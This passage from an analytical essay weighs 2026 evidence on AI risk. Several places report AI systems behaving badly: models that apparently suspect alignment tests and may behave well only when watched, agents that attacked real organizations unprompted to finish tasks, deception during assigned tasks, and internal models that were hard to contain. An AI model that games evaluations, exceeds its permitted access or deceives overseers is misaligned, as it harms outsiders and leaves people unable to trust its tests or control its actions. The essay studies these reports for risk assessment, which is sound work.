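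But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. In a British test of a pre-release version, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model that suspected a test 96% of the time, and behaved badly only when it didn't, would misbehave in 4% of cases, which is close to the 3.1% that Anthropic measured. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't show that Mythos 5.2 works that way, but a low rate of misbehavior can't rule it out.

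Opus 5.5 misbehaved in 3.3% of scenarios, almost the same rate, although it voiced suspicion less often. If suspicion were the main cause of the good behavior, Opus 5.5 should have misbehaved noticeably more often. The improvement since Mythos 5 is therefore probably real, at least in part.

### Damage so far

By early December nobody had reported a catastrophe of the kind SB 1047 described, such as mass casualties from a weapon built with the help of AI. The known break-ins by AI agents harmed real organizations, but the reported damage consisted of stolen data, deleted records, and cleanup work.

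Clubic (2026) reports that the number of new software flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, roughly the same share as before. At that rate, the number of exploited flaws has about doubled, from fewer than 700 for 2025 to about 1,400 for 2026, though a sceptic can still conclude that finding a flaw rarely leads to an attack. The 2026 number may yet rise, because attackers have had little time to use the flaws from the autumn.

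In October, AI-assisted audits found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. Many people expected attackers to use AI to exploit the flaws before sites were repaired. Five days after the emergency fixes, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. Precautions prompted by the alarm may be part of the reason, so the lack of reports doesn't show that the alarm was false. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

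Predictions were much worse than the recorded harm. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports. Several signatories sell AI or security products and could profit from the preparations. But they also see attacks that the public doesn't, and victims of espionage may not find out for years.

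### Models that outsiders have not tested

Nearly all of this evidence concerns models that the companies have released or shown to outside testers. On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. According to Axios, both companies have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

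OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold models back. Neither company disputed the employees' account in the responses Axios reported.

The employees have seen evidence that nobody outside their companies can examine. They have little obvious reason to exaggerate the dangers of their own products, although they may have been worried about AI before they joined. But outsiders don't know how many employees "many" refers to, which tests they had in mind, or how the models failed. Casper and colleagues' process rules would let a government fill these gaps by asking for the test results.

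### Slight, fair or very strong

Hill never defined his three grades. In the worked examples based on his cases, acting on the factory oil required evidence about five times as probable if the hazard was real as if it was not, and forcing people to stop smoking required a ratio of about 170. The grades below are judgments, with those figures as a rough guide to "fair" and "very strong", and each grade applies to one claim.

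| Claim | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The best models can take over a hardened network that nobody is actively defending | 23 successes in 23 completed runs | Very strong |
| They can do the same against an alert security team | The same runs, and attacks on real companies | Fair |
| AI can find new weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Separate discoveries by two companies, confirmed by a British agency | Very strong |
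| AI gives novices substantial help toward a biological weapon | An inconclusive trial and tests that couldn't rule it out | Slight |
| Models sometimes harm outsiders to finish a task | Incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI | Very strong |
| The newest models do this much less often | Developers' own tests | Fair |
| Models have lasting aims of their own that they hide from people | A few cases of deception, all during assigned tasks | Slight |
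| AI will cause a global catastrophe unless governments restrict it | All of the above | Slight |

The claim that models sometimes harm outsiders deserves its grade because three organizations saw the behavior in models from two developers and under different conditions. Hill put "a good deal of weight" on similar results reached in quite different ways. The same incidents are much weaker evidence of hidden aims. A model trying only to finish its task would break into a company to get the answers, and so might a model with hidden aims, so the likelihood ratio is not far above 1.

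The lack of a catastrophe is also slight evidence. If the true risk were 1% a year, a year without a catastrophe would be 99% likely, compared with 100% if there were no risk, so one such year does little to show which is true.

The February finding on loss of control mostly still stands but needs revising. Models now have more of the abilities that Bengio and colleagues had in mind, and they have attacked real systems without being asked to. Anthropic discovered its four incidents only later, when it searched records of past tests. But AISI shut down its runs within an hour of the alert, and no model is known to have kept itself running against its operators' wishes.

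Very strong evidence of a capability can also change the probability of catastrophe less than people expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe requires a capable enough model (50%), a person or model that uses the capability for mass harm (15%), and defenses that fail to stop it (20%). Multiplying these gives a probability of 1.5%. If new tests make the capability certain, the probability doubles to 3%. That is enough to justify mandatory testing, which had a 2% threshold in the earlier comparison of four measures, but far below the 40% needed for a pause.

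A sceptic could accept every capability result and still estimate 1.5%, arguing that defenders with the same models will fix flaws faster and so halve the chance that defenses fail. Someone more alarmed could use the same results to arrive at 15%, raising the second number to 30% and the third to 50% because agents attacked strangers unprompted and models recognize some tests. The disagreement is now about how well defenses hold against real attackers and how models behave when they don't suspect a test, so more demonstrations of hacking ability won't settle it.
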